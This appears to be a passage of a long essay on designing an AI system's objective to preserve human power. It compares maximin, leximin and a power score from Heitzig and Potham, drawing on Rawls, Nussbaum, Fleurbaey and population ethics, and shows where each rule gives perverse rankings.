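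This reply is less convincing when a capable AI system is choosing. Rawls was considering a choice between a few broad sets of institutions, which can't take resources from a million people and direct them to one patient. An AI system that plans in detail may be able to. It would also search a huge number of options for the one with the highest minimum. If even one of them raises the minimum slightly but causes disastrous losses for everyone else, a strict maximiser will choose it unless another option raises the minimum at least as far. So even if gains are linked under nearly all policies, they may not be linked under the policy the system selects.

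A third possibility is to average over the lowest fraction of people, such as the lowest tenth. This rule rejects the city's programme, because the lowest tenth contains about 100,000 people, and nearly all of them would fall from 9 bits to 1.58. Noise also distorts it less. Among the million people with 5 bits, the average of the lowest tenth of the estimates is about 4.1 bits, which is 0.9 too low, but this error doesn't keep growing with the population. The person who really has 4 bits has about a 76% chance of falling within the lowest tenth, compared with a 0.3% chance of having the lowest estimate.

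Averaging over the lowest tenth reduces both tyrannies but doesn't eliminate them. If that tenth has 2 bits each and everyone else has 9, raising the tenth to 2.01 and cutting everyone else to 2.02 counts as an improvement. Bits are simply added up within the tenth, so taking the paralysed resident's last bit also counts as an improvement if eleven others in the tenth gain a tenth of a bit each. Using a smaller fraction gives the resident more weight but makes the system more likely to act on errors, and at one person in a million the rule is maximin again.

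## What happens when someone's power cannot be raised?

Suppose one of three people is permanently unconscious and nothing an AI system can do will change this. That person has 0 bits of power under every policy. The other two have 9 bits each if the system leaves them alone, 10 each if it helps them, and 0 each if it permanently sedates them. The lowest number in each of (0, 9, 9), (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0) is 0, so maximin ranks the three policies equally. This is a floor effect, in which one person's power fixes the minimum under every policy.

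Maximin doesn't even object to the sedation, because nobody can have less than 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham guarantee this by requiring that the world always meet at least one goal on each person's list, which keeps the sum inside the logarithm at 1 or more. (The dam example left this requirement out, which is how Ben could score −1 bit.)

Van Parijs (2021), in *Unjust inequalities*, distinguishes three readings of maximin when the worst-off person's level stays the same. On the plain reading, the options tie. On a stricter reading, which he finds in a 1958 article by Rawls, an inequality is acceptable only if it makes the worst-off better off. On a laxer reading, it is unacceptable only if it makes them worse off. Van Parijs doubts that the choice matters much in practice. If (1, 1) and (1, 2) are both possible, something like (1.1, 1.9) probably is too, and it is better on all three readings.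 But this assumes that some of the gain can be transferred to the worst-off person, which is impossible if that person is permanently unconscious. On the stricter reading, it would then be better to sedate everybody, since the other two people's 9 bits do not benefit the worst-off person.

Leximin moves on to the second-lowest level, which is 10 if the system helps, 9 if it does nothing and 0 if it sedates. It therefore ranks the policies in the sensible order. Because leximin satisfies separability, the unconscious person doesn't affect the ranking.

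Heitzig and Potham's score P also satisfies separability, but the system's partly random choices become more random when there are people it cannot help. Each of them adds 1 to the sum inside P under every policy, so the sums become proportionally closer. If we add ten permanently unconscious people to the earlier example with policies A to D and ξ = 1, the chance that the system chooses D, the best policy, falls from 41% to 26%, and the chance that it chooses B, the worst, rises from 6% to 23%. If a fifth policy would reduce the other three people to 0 bits, the system picks it about once in 16,000 choices without the ten and once in 12 with them. Leaving the ten constant terms out of the sum prevents this and does not make those ten people worse off.

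### When a tiny gain is possible

Leximin's repair works only for exact ties. Suppose an experimental treatment could raise the unconscious person's power from 0 to 0.001 bits, which under Heitzig and Potham's measure amounts to a 2.6% chance of attaining one more goal, but would leave the other two people with 0.01 bits each instead of 10. Leximin ranks (0.001, 0.01, 0.01) above (0, 10, 10), so the other two would have to give up nearly all their power for that small chance, though they would owe the patient nothing if the patient's power could not be raised.

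A system that reasons with probabilities would seldom put a patient's prospects at exactly zero. A one-in-a-million chance of attaining one more goal adds about 1.4 trillionths of a bit to the patient's power, and leximin would still give that gain priority over everything else.

Heitzig and Potham's formula makes exact ties rarer still, because it counts any goal that comes about, even if the person did nothing to cause it. Suppose a patient's two goals are open curtains and closed curtains, and a robot opens and closes the curtains every day. By this formula the patient has almost 1 bit of power, about as much as the paralysed resident who can choose between two goals. A maximin system could therefore raise the minimum by moving curtains, though the patient's empowerment would stay at 0 because nothing they do affects the curtains. A designer who uses goal attainment should subtract what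 would have happened anyway.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to exclude anyone whose power the system can't raise by more than some small amount. This solves the case of the experimental treatment, because (10, 10) beats (0.01, 0.01) once the patient is excluded. Under leximin, though, excluding someone whose power is exactly the same under every option makes no difference, so the remedy matters only for people who could gain something.

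Exclusion mishandles a conscious patient whom doctors have wrongly diagnosed as unconscious. With the right device the patient might be able to choose between two goals, but a system that has struck them off has no reason to look for one. And if the list changes as people's prospects change, the system can raise the minimum by putting the worst-off person beyond help. Starting from (1, 5, 5), it could sedate the first person permanently and be left with (5, 5). (Dropping the dead from the list creates a similar incentive.)

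Another remedy divides each person's power by the most they could attain. The paralysed resident in the city example has 1 bit out of a possible 1.007, or 99%. The engineering programme would cut everyone else from 9 bits out of a possible 9 to 1.58, or 18%, so maximin over these shares rules it out. But someone with 0.9 bits out of a possible 1 then counts as better off than someone with 8 out of a possible 10, so the system helps the second person first, even though they already have more power. A medical advance can also make someone count as worse off. If researchers found a way for the paralysed resident to reach 9 bits, the resident's share would fall from 99% to 11% until the treatment arrived.

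It is also hard to say what a person "could attain". McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, looked for a similar standard for wellbeing, one that would explain why a dog with a low level of wellbeing may be flourishing while a human at the same level is badly off. He tested several candidates:

- **What is normal for the species.** Suppose that scientists give a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, and brain damage later returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. By this standard it is no worse off than any other chimpanzee, though it has clearly suffered a misfortune.
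- **The highest capacities the individual has ever had.** An infant whose brain damage halts all further development has never had more than it has now, so it doesn't count as badly off.
- **The highest capacities the individual has had or was born with the potential to have.** McMahan prefers this standard. But if two infants in neighbouring cots are in the same condition, one from an injury and the other from conception, only the injured one counts as badly off. He concedes that he can't answer every objection.

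Whether the remedy works depends on the standard. If the standard is a person's own peak, an adult who had 9 bits before losing consciousness for good is at 0%, so they are at the bottom again and the floor effect returns. If the standard is what they can attain from now on, their share is 0 divided by 0, and the designer has to decide how to treat it. McMahan thinks that a being without even the capacity for consciousness can't be badly off, which would justify leaving out someone who never had that capacity but doesn't settle the case of someone who lost it.

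A designer could instead tell the system to ignore differences below a fixed size, say 0.01 bits, and move on to the next-lowest level. The system would then also ignore the experimental treatment's benefit of 0.001 bits. But treating near-ties as ties can make the ranking intransitive, as in the earlier example with levels around 1 bit. Suppose a somewhat better treatment would take the patient and one other person from (0, 9) to (0.006, 6) for half the budget, or to (0.012, 3) for all of it. The system then prefers spending nothing to spending half, half to everything, and everything to nothing. Rounding levels to the nearest 0.01 bits again removes the cycle, but then a treatment that brings the patient to 0.0049 bits is treated as having no benefit, while one that brings them to 0.0051 takes priority over everyone else.

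A rule that ignores small gains also fails when help comes in small steps. If each of 200 physiotherapy sessions adds 0.005 bits to a patient's power, the whole course adds one bit, but a system that evaluates each session separately will never start the course.

The remaining remedy compares people's gains and losses from a baseline, such as the power they would have if the system did nothing. From a baseline of (0, 9, 9), sedation changes people's power by (0, −9, −9) and the experimental treatment by (0.001, −8.99, −8.99). Maximin over the changes rejects both. But the rule no longer puts the least powerful first. From (1, 9, 9), suppose the system can either give the first person another bit, a change of (1, 0, 0), or give the other two a tenth of a bit each, a change of (0, 0.1, 0.1). Leximin over the changes chooses the second option because it leaves fewer people with no gain. The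 rule also protects power that people should not have. If Ana has 12 bits because she controls Ben, who has 1, and freeing Ben would leave each of them with 9, the rule rejects the change because Ana would lose 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham mention a baseline for the whole population, under which an AI system with other aims must never let their long-term score fall below its starting value. They warn that there may be no policy that meets this constraint. A baseline for each individual would be even harder to meet, because a single person whose power is bound to decline with age would make it impossible. A state of nature would not provide a neutral baseline either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) points out that states of nature are artificial constructs whose implications depend on what theorists build into them.

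### Rawls's fully cooperating members

Exclusion has a precedent in Rawls's theory. Rawls assumed that citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", and he left severe and permanent disabilities to a later stage, when legislators apply his principles. This assumption protects the difference principle from floor effects, because institutions can help everyone who remains in the worst-off group. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes his admission that what society owes disabled people is a problem on which his theory "may fail".

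Nussbaum thinks it does fail, and that the cause lies deeper than one assumption. A social contract is a deal for mutual advantage among people with roughly equal abilities, so society does not design its institutions for people with severe mental disabilities, and their needs become an afterthought. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that Rawls ignores dependency, which is a normal part of every life. Children, the very old and people recovering from surgery all depend on others, so their carers need support too. Nussbaum cites a 1998 estimate that nearly one US household in four was providing home care for a relative or friend over fifty. An AI system that excluded people whenever it could do little to raise their power might exclude most of us at some point.

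Rawls's defenders disagree about how much his theory has to change to include disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Cureton regards their exclusion as an idealisation that doesn't make their claims any less urgent, and Cynthia Stark would include them when society writes its constitution. Henry Richardson would include them from the start. Nussbaum accepts this as an improvement but thinks it departs from Rawls more radically than Richardson admits. Wong, in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, argues that it would be irrational for the contracting parties to exclude the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities. Postponing inclusion is little help to an AI designer, because an objective function has no later stage for including people unless someone adds one.

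The problem is different for someone like Kittay's daughter Sesha, because power seems to be the wrong thing to measure for her, whichever rule combines it across people. Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities, and she will never walk, talk or read. She loves music and pretty dresses, and she hugs her parents. A system that counted her attainable goals would probably put her close to 0 bits, and would then either devote a lot of resources to raising that number or leave her out. Neither would give her the companionship and love that Nussbaum says she needs to flourish in her own way.

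How much help a person can use also depends on their surroundings. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors said that redesigning society to include people with cognitive impairments would be like a family playing only the card games its youngest child can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a family can play several games, and not every game has to include everyone. Some changes, such as simpler instructions and flexible working hours, also help other people. Having to choose between helping one person and helping everyone else is therefore less common than the examples suggest, and a system should be slow to conclude that someone is beyond help.

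### Van Parijs's separate rule for special needs

Van Parijs's separate provision for people with disabilities rests on a test from *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity* (1990), which generalises one that Bruce Ackerman had proposed for genetic differences. A person's endowment is their abilities and resources together. One endowment dominates another if everyone in society, whatever they want from life, would prefer it. Suppose everyone would prefer Ana's endowment to that of Ben, who is blind. Ben then receives money until at least one person would be just as happy with his endowment as with Ana's. The transfers stop at that point, even if more money would widen Ben's options further, so there is a limit to what he can receive.

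These transfers take priority over the basic income that Van Parijs wants for everyone. He expected that in a healthy, wealthy and diverse society, only a small minority would qualify for them, leaving enough money for a substantial basic income (quoted in Williams 1999, *Resource Egalitarianism and the Limits to Basic Income*). Williams replies that Van Parijs has not ruled out a stricter principle of compensation, which would leave less for the basic income.

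Diversity reduces the compensation needed partly for a bad reason, since a single eccentric who sincerely prefers blindness can end Ben's claim. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006) describes a stricter family of tests. Every group of a given size that includes Ben must contain someone who thinks Ben is at least as well off as Ana, and the same must hold for every other pair of people. If the group is the whole society, this is undominated diversity. If the group is Ben alone, he must not envy anyone. The rule uses the smallest group size for which the available resources are enough to pass the test.

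*Liberal Resourcism* (2013) shows that even comparisons everyone agrees on lead to incoherence if a theory also lets people judge which of their own possible endowments are better. Suppose Ana is equally happy with 4 units of mobility and 4 of money or with 5 and 1, while Ben is equally happy with 3 and 3 or with 6 and 2. Ana has more of both goods than Ben when she has (4, 4) and he has (3, 3), but less of both when she has (5, 1) and he has (6, 2). Since each is indifferent between their own two endowments, the theory implies that Ana is both better off and worse off than Ben.

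Undominated diversity cannot be achieved for a permanently unconscious person, because nobody would take that person's endowment however much money came with it. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also describe a rule that uses one shared set of preferences to value all endowments and makes them as equal as possible. When resources can't fully make up for a disadvantage, this rule gives them all to the disadvantaged, as leximin does with the experimental treatment.

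Amartya Sen proposed a more modest principle, which concerns what people receive. He was responding to the fact that maximising total wellbeing can give a disabled person less money if they get less out of each extra dollar. In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's version, his Weak Equity Axiom requires that someone who would be worse off than another person at every level of income must receive at least as much income as that person. An AI system could follow the same idea by excluding from the leximin comparison people it can barely help, while guaranteeing them at least an equal share of resources. For Sesha, that share could pay for music and company, even if it never raised her score.

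## Should an AI system protect people's expected power or the power they end up with?

An AI system rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to. If chance affects how much power people end up with, the system can identify the worst-off person by comparing either people's expected power or the power they have in each possible outcome. Economists call these approaches ex ante and ex post, respectively. Let Iᵢ be the power that person i ends up with, and let E[ ] be the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

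- **Ex ante maximin** chooses the option with the highest min E[Iᵢ]. It works out each person's expected power and takes the lowest.
- **Ex post maximin** chooses the option with the highest E[min Iᵢ]. It takes the lowest level in each outcome and averages these levels.

Suppose an AI system can either toss a coin to decide which of two people gets 3 bits of power and which gets 1, or give each of them 1.5 bits for certain. The toss gives each person an expected 2 bits, so a system using ex ante maximin chooses the toss. But one person ends up with 1 bit however the coin lands, so a system using ex post maximin chooses the certain 1.5 bits.

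The ex ante figure is never smaller than the ex post one. In every outcome, the lowest level is at most person j's level, whoever j is, so the average lowest level is at most E[Iⱼ]. This is also true of the person with the lowest expected power, which gives

E[min Iᵢ] ≤ min E[Iᵢ]

The two sides are equal only if that person has the least power, alone or tied, in every possible outcome. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference for someone like the paralysed resident, who is far below everyone else whatever happens. It matters when chance could leave any of several people with the least power.

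Researchers who train AI systems to pursue several objectives at once face the same choice. They use a scalarising function, such as a sum or a minimum, to turn several rewards into one number. Applying it to the average rewards gives the scalarised expected return, and applying it to each run's rewards before averaging gives the expected scalarised return. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that the two agree if the function is linear, like the plain sum, but can otherwise lead to different optimal policies. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 1.5 units per step on both objectives and another averages 1, but the first scores zero in every run when the function is applied to each run's rewards.

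Averages are a better guide when the same kind of choice comes up often. If the system tosses the coin every day for 100 days, each person's average will be close to 2 bits, and the lower of the two averages will be about 1.92. Ex post maximin over these averages therefore also ranks tossing above a steady 1.5 bits. If a loss is irreversible, though, later tosses can't make up for it.

Ex post maximin does not guarantee anyone a minimum either. It ranks an even chance of 4 bits for everyone or 0 for everyone above a sure 1.9 bits each. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a study of where to put a facility that people have to travel to, makes the same point about its own ex post criterion. That criterion averages the greatest travel burden on any one person across outcomes and doesn't require every outcome to be fair.

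### The case for fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory with an example about a prize that two people can't share. Suppose Ana and Ben both have 0 bits, and a system has one device that would give 1 bit to whoever receives it. The system can hand the device to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Either way, one person ends up with 1 bit and the other with 0, so the sum and ex post maximin rank the options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Ex ante maximin also ranks the toss higher, since it raises the lowest expected level from 0 to 0.5 bits.

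The earlier argument for drawing lots over the dam also depends on measuring power before the draw. At that point, Ana and Ben each have about 0.17 bits. Afterwards, one has 1 bit and the other has −1, the same split as if Ana had always been in charge. Someone who counts only the power people end up with therefore has no reason to prefer drawing lots.

Defenders of lotteries can say that a fair draw shows respect for the loser's claim, which *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* discusses as the expressive value of lotteries. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) instead argues that if losing a fair lottery is better than never having had a chance, the measure of how well off people are should already include the difference. That works for a broad measure of how well someone's life goes, but not for human power, because having once had a chance doesn't let Ben attain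 any more goals. A system that measures only power would need to treat fairness as a separate consideration, perhaps using it to choose between options that are otherwise equally good.

### The case for judging outcomes

Fleurbaey's main argument against the ex ante approach uses an example in which the climate will change in one of two ways. Either people at high latitudes gain and people near the equator suffer, or the reverse happens. Both outcomes are much more unequal than the present and clearly worse overall. But if each person's chance of gaining makes up for their chance of losing, no one's expected level falls, so an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be a disaster.

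This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is worse if its result is worse however chance turns out. Ex ante maximin also violates it by choosing the coin toss between 3 bits and 1 over the sure option, (1.5, 1.5), because maximin ranks both possible results of the toss, (3, 1) and (1, 3), below (1.5, 1.5). Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares our values and already knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend the sure option in either case, so we can choose it without knowing how the coin will land.

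Ex post maximin violates a different principle, unanimity over prospects. Both people expect more power from the toss, but ex post maximin ranks the sure option higher. Fleurbaey replies that they agree only because neither knows who will lose. Once they found out, the loser would prefer the sure option, and Fleurbaey thinks informed preferences deserve more respect than uninformed ones. When everyone shares the same fate, learning the outcome would not divide them in this way, and ex post maximin ranks options by expected power.

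He also derived an ex post form of leximin. It sorts people's levels within each outcome, averages the lowest levels across outcomes, then the second-lowest and so on, and compares the resulting lists by leximin. This is the only rule that satisfies dominance, anonymity, a version of Hammond equity, and unanimity limited to risks that never change who is above whom. Ex ante leximin satisfies all of these except dominance.

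I find the separability problem, which Fleurbaey treats as a serious challenge, harder to answer.

Suppose Ana and Ben have 2 bits of power each, and Ana is offered an even chance of 4.2 bits or 0.2, which raises her expected power to 2.2 and doesn't affect Ben. The expected minimum falls from 2 to 1.1, so ex post maximin forbids the gamble. If Ben had 5 bits, Ana would be the worst-off person either way, and the rule would allow it. Ana's freedom to take a risk therefore depends on how much power Ben has. This is hard to avoid, because Fleurbaey proved that if a rule satisfies dominance and also lets any group take a shared risk that benefits all its members in expectation and affects nobody else, it must follow a weighted sum of people's expected levels.

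### Deciding before or after the coin lands

Maximin can also lead to different allocations depending on when the system applies it. Suppose the system has one unit of computing time to divide between Ana and Ben tomorrow, and a coin toss will decide which of them has a task that it is especially good at. That person would gain 3 bits from the whole unit, the other would gain 1, and smaller shares would bring proportionally less. If the system applies maximin after the toss, it gives a quarter of the time to the person with the suitable task and the rest to the other, so each gains 0.75 bits. If it instead applies maximin to their expected gains today (ex ante maximin), it promises all the time to whoever gets the suitable task, and each can expect 1.5 bits. But if it applies maximin again after the toss, it has to break that promise and divide the time so that each gains 0.75 bits.

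Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about this effect. Under the first, only utilitarian rules, which maximise a sum, satisfy the Pareto principle and never let the timing of the decision change anyone's expected level. The second weakens the timing condition, requiring only that deciding early never lowers anyone's expected level, and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet these conditions. In the example, planning early doubles what both people can expect, but only if the system keeps its promise.

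Once Ana has won the toss for the device that she and Ben can't share, handing it to her gives Ben an expected 0 bits, while another toss would give him 0.5. A system that applied ex ante maximin again at every step would therefore keep tossing and never hand the device over. According to Fleurbaey, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that decisions can depend on the past, so that a lottery Ben has already lost still counts as his fair chance. An AI system could follow this advice if it kept a record of past lotteries and fixed the date from which it calculates expectations. Ex post maximin needs no such record, because news about the coin only removes outcomes from the average.

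### Combining the two views

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, models people who care about both chances and results. The value of a lottery over payoffs x is

V = δ·U(E[x]) + (1 − δ)·E[U(x)]

Here U is a person's own payoff minus penalties for envy and guilt, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. Saito cites an experiment in which 60 people could keep one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. Someone with δ = 0 would not prefer the lottery to both other options, because they would value it halfway between keeping and giving. The experiment is evidence that some people value fair chances, though not that an AI system should.

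If we replace U with the lowest level of power, the toss between 3 bits and 1 scores 2δ + (1 − δ) = 1 + δ, which is 1.6 at δ = 0.6. The toss then ranks above a sure 1.5 bits each, which violates dominance because both results of the toss are worse by maximin. It also ranks below a sure 1.7 bits each, which violates unanimity because both people expect 2 bits from the toss. Fleurbaey objected to an earlier proposal of this kind for violating both conditions at once.

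| Rule | Statewise dominance | Unanimity over prospects | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante maximin | No | Yes | Only with a record of past lotteries |
| Ex post maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixture (δ between 0 and 1) | No | No | Only with a record of past lotteries |

### Eight billion separate risks

Ex post maximin has a further problem in large populations. Suppose that each of N people has 1 bit and independently risks falling to 0 with probability p. The lowest level is 1 only if nobody falls, so the expected minimum is (1 − p)^N. The lowest expected level is 1 − p, however many people there are. For 8 billion people, the expected minimum is as follows:

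| Each person's risk | Average number who fall | Expected minimum (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Cutting the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million would save almost 800 million people from losing their last choice, but it barely changes the expected minimum. Ex post maximin ranks this below leaving the risk at 1 in 10 and giving a billionth of a bit to everyone who would otherwise lose their last choice. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) found a similar contrast between ex ante and ex post guarantees when a limited supply is rationed under uncertain demand. The best achievable ex post guarantee depends on the number of people, while the ex ante one doesn't, because the ex ante problem splits into a separate problem for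 each person.

The problem is worse when people share a risk. If a single event, such as the failure of a system that everyone relies on, has a 10% chance of reducing all 8 billion people to 0 bits, the expected minimum is 0.9. Ex post maximin therefore ranks this danger as better than independent risks of 1 in a million per person, even though it has 100,000 times as many victims on average. Fleurbaey suspects that people fear shared catastrophes mainly because of the harm to later generations, whom a full comparison should include anyway. That may explain why a shared loss shouldn't count for more than the same losses spread out, but it doesn't justify counting it for so much less.

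### The order of aggregation in Heitzig and Potham's objective

Heitzig and Potham's main order combines across people before combining across time, and their alternative reverses this. The main order also combines possible futures last, which makes it closer to the ex post view. The alternative is closer to the ex ante view because it combines each person's possible futures before comparing people.

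Two further parameters matter here: η, the aversion to ups and downs over time, and ρ, the aversion to uncertainty. If both are 1 and we look at a single future moment, the system prefers options with a lower value of

- E[Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)] in the main order
- Σ (E[2^(−I_h)])^ξ in the alternative

At ξ = 1 these are the same, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. They are also the same over many moments if the discount factors match. At ξ = 2 they treat the coin toss differently. The main order gives the toss a score of 0.266 and the sure 1.5 bits a score of 0.250. Lower scores are better, so the system takes the sure option. The alternative gives the toss 0.195 and the sure option 0.250, so the system tosses the coin. The orders can differ even without uncertainty, because the alternative's effective inequality aversion is ξ·η·ρ rather than ξ. With ξ = 1, η = 2 and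 ρ = 1, the main order ranks policy A (1, 5, 5) above B (2, 2, 2), and the alternative does the reverse.

With η = ρ = 1, the main order gives a sensible result for the 8 billion people. It adds up everyone's expected contribution, so whether the risks are shared makes no difference, and the system prefers the 1-in-a-million risks to the 10% catastrophe for any ξ.

But ξ then also controls how much risk the system accepts on everyone's behalf. Suppose that everyone will have 9 bits with a probability of 99.9% and 0 bits otherwise. At ξ = 10, the main order ranks this gamble below everyone having 1 bit for certain. Everyone has equal power in every outcome of both options, so a concern for equality can't explain this ranking. As ξ grows, the objective comes to depend only on the lowest power anyone could have in any possible outcome, however unlikely. In the alternative order, ξ has no effect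 on risks that everyone shares equally, and the same gamble ranks equal to everyone having about 8.4 bits for certain. However, the alternative order can violate dominance, as it does when it chooses the coin toss at ξ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms also allow a version that maximises the plain expectation of P. They set it aside because they wanted the system to reduce uncertainty. For a single moment, this version satisfies dominance and ranks risks by expected bits when everyone shares them equally. At ξ = 33, however, it ranks the 10% chance of universal catastrophe as better than the separate 1-in-a-million risks, as ex post maximin does.

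### Leximin in the selection of citizens' assemblies

Ex ante leximin is already used to share out a small amount of political power in citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen people to advise on policy. Organisers invite thousands of people, then randomly draw a panel of volunteers that meets quotas for traits like age, gender and education. Volunteers from overrepresented groups, such as graduates, can have hardly any chance of a seat. Most volunteers get no seat whichever panel is drawn, so the worst outcome is the same for every panel and ex post maximin can't choose between them.

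*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) therefore applied leximin to each volunteer's probability of selection, within the limits set by the quotas. It compared this algorithm with an older one on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. In the median assembly, the older algorithm gave 46% of the volunteers a lower chance than anyone had under leximin. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the new algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

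People's individual chances of selection don't show who gets selected together. If four people compete for two seats, each has an even chance whether the organisers draw from all six possible pairs or split them into two fixed pairs and toss a coin to choose one. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the leximin method uses only a few of the possible panels, so some volunteers' chances can be strongly linked. They developed a method that can keep the leximin probabilities while making the draw otherwise as random as possible.

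The quotas add an ex post requirement, because every possible panel has to meet them. An AI system allocating something indivisible could work the same way, first ruling out options that might leave someone with almost no power and then using leximin to set each person's chance of receiving it. With 8 billion people, though, nearly every option might carry that risk, so the system would have to limit the risk rather than rule it out.

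## How do births and deaths change what the AI system is rewarded for?

So far, every comparison has involved the same people under each option. But an AI system that runs a hospital or a housing programme also affects who is born and how long people live. It therefore has to rank lists of people's power that differ in length, and maximin and leximin then reward things that nobody intended.

### Adding a person

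Under maximin, adding a person can never improve an outcome if everyone else's power stays the same. For example, policy D leaves three people with (2, 2, 6) bits. If a fourth person arrives with 3 bits, the lowest level is still 2, so the outcome is no better or worse. If the newcomer has 0.5 bits instead, the lowest level drops to 0.5, so the outcome is worse.

Babies have very little power. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a baby's score depends on how steeply the system discounts goals that take a long time to reach. Suppose a baby will be able to attain any of 512 goals at the age of 20, and the world already meets one of them. With ζ = 2 and a discount of 10% a year, the baby has 3.1 bits today. With a discount of 20% a year, it has 0.1. At the 20% discount, maximin ranks a world of three people with 0.2 bits each above a world with a baby and three people with 9 bits each, so the system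 would take nearly all of three people's power to prevent one birth.

Heitzig and Potham's score P is stricter than maximin, because every person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum inside it and so lowers the score. At ξ = 1, adding someone with 3 bits to (2, 2, 6) lowers P from 0.96 to 0.64. If n people all have x bits,

P = ξx − log₂ n

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit, and everyone would need another 1/ξ bits to make up for it. At ξ = 1, eight billion people with 9 bits each score −23.9, which is lower than the score of 0 for one person with no choice. At ξ = 10, the eight billion score 57.1, still lower than the score of 58 for one person with 5.8 bits.

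Even if babies were as powerful as adults, they would need a share of scarce resources. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, models a generation that can use up a natural resource or leave some of it to its children. Suppose regrowth and better technology double what the children get from each unit left to them. If there are as many children as parents, equal consumption gives each person two-thirds of what a parent could have consumed without children. In this model, maximin therefore recommends having no children, however fast productivity grows.

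### Removing a person

If one of the people with 2 bits dies and drops off the list, P rises from 0.96 to 1.91. Helping that person could never raise P above 1.91, even if their power grew without limit. The disempowerment focus axiom guarantees this limit, so the system always gains more from removing someone than from any help it could give them.

The first such death does not change the maximin value, because another person still has 2 bits. If that person dies too, the lowest level rises to 6 bits.

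The system could improve its score without killing anyone. If it allocated intensive-care beds, it could give low priority to patients who would survive with very little power. It could also lose track of people or classify them as outside the population it serves. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that questions about population ethics and who counts as human might arise in very large contexts, and in 2026 they wrote that this was likely. Their formula uses one fixed list of people for every state of the world, so a designer has to decide what happens to the list when someone is born or dies.

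A similar problem arises over time. The reward in the 2025 version is always negative, so if human extinction ended the count, the system would get a higher total reward the sooner extinction came. The alternative order from 2026, which first combines each person's power over their lifetime, doesn't avoid this. If the count stops at death, then with η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, someone who has 3 bits of power in every decade has a lifetime power of 1 bit if they live for four decades and 0 bits if they live for eight.

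The obvious fix is to keep the dead on the list at 0 bits. P then falls from 0.96 to −0.34 when one of the people with 2 bits dies. Over the same eight decades, the shorter life scores −2.17 and the longer one still scores 0, so the system has a reason to keep people alive.

But this repair makes maximin useless, because once anybody on the list has died, the minimum is fixed at 0, which is the floor effect again. Leximin avoids the floor effect but gives absolute priority to preventing one more death. An AI system following it would reduce any number of people to 0.01 bits of power each to keep one person alive with 0.01 bits.

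A fixed list also raises the question of how to treat people who haven't been born yet. If the list includes a possible fourth person at 0 bits, P starts at −0.60 and rises to 0.64 when that person is born and has 3 bits. If the person instead joins the list only at birth, P falls from 0.96 to 0.64. A system that listed every possible person from the start would therefore have a reason to cause as many births as it could.

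### Critical levels

This bookkeeping determines the critical level, a term from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. It is the level at which an extra person makes a situation neither better nor worse, if nobody else is affected. P has an infinite critical level, but listing the unborn at 0 bits sets it to 0.

Economists usually discuss critical levels for lifetime wellbeing, where a life is worth living if it scores above 0. Measuring over a whole lifetime keeps a newborn from counting among the worst-off merely because of its age. No number of bits of power marks the point where a life becomes worth living, since a person with few options may be happy, so a designer who wants a critical level has to choose one on other grounds.

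Three unwelcome conclusions serve as tests for rules of this kind:

- **Repugnant conclusion.** For any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit gave this conclusion its name.
- **Very sadistic conclusion.** For any population with terrible lives, some large population with lives worth living is worse.
- **Reversed repugnant conclusion.** For any population with excellent lives, a single person with a slightly better life is better.

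*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) explains that a priority-weighted sum leads to the repugnant conclusion if the critical level is 0 or lower, and to the very sadistic conclusion if it is above 0.

The same thing happens if we give P a finite critical level. Suppose ξ = 1 and the critical level is 1 bit, so that a person with I bits contributes ½ − 2^(−I) to the total. Losing someone with 2 bits now lowers the total by 0.25, as it should. But 145 people with 1.01 bits each add more to the total than one person with 10 bits, which amounts to the repugnant conclusion just above the critical level. And adding 14 people with 0.9 bits each is worse than adding one person with no choice at all.

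### Extending maximin and leximin

*Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size* (Bossert, 1990) derives a version of maximin from an axiom about adding one person. This version ranks populations by the level of their worst-off member, regardless of population size. It avoids the repugnant and very sadistic conclusions but not the reversed repugnant conclusion, since it ranks one person with 5.01 bits above eight billion people with 5 bits each.

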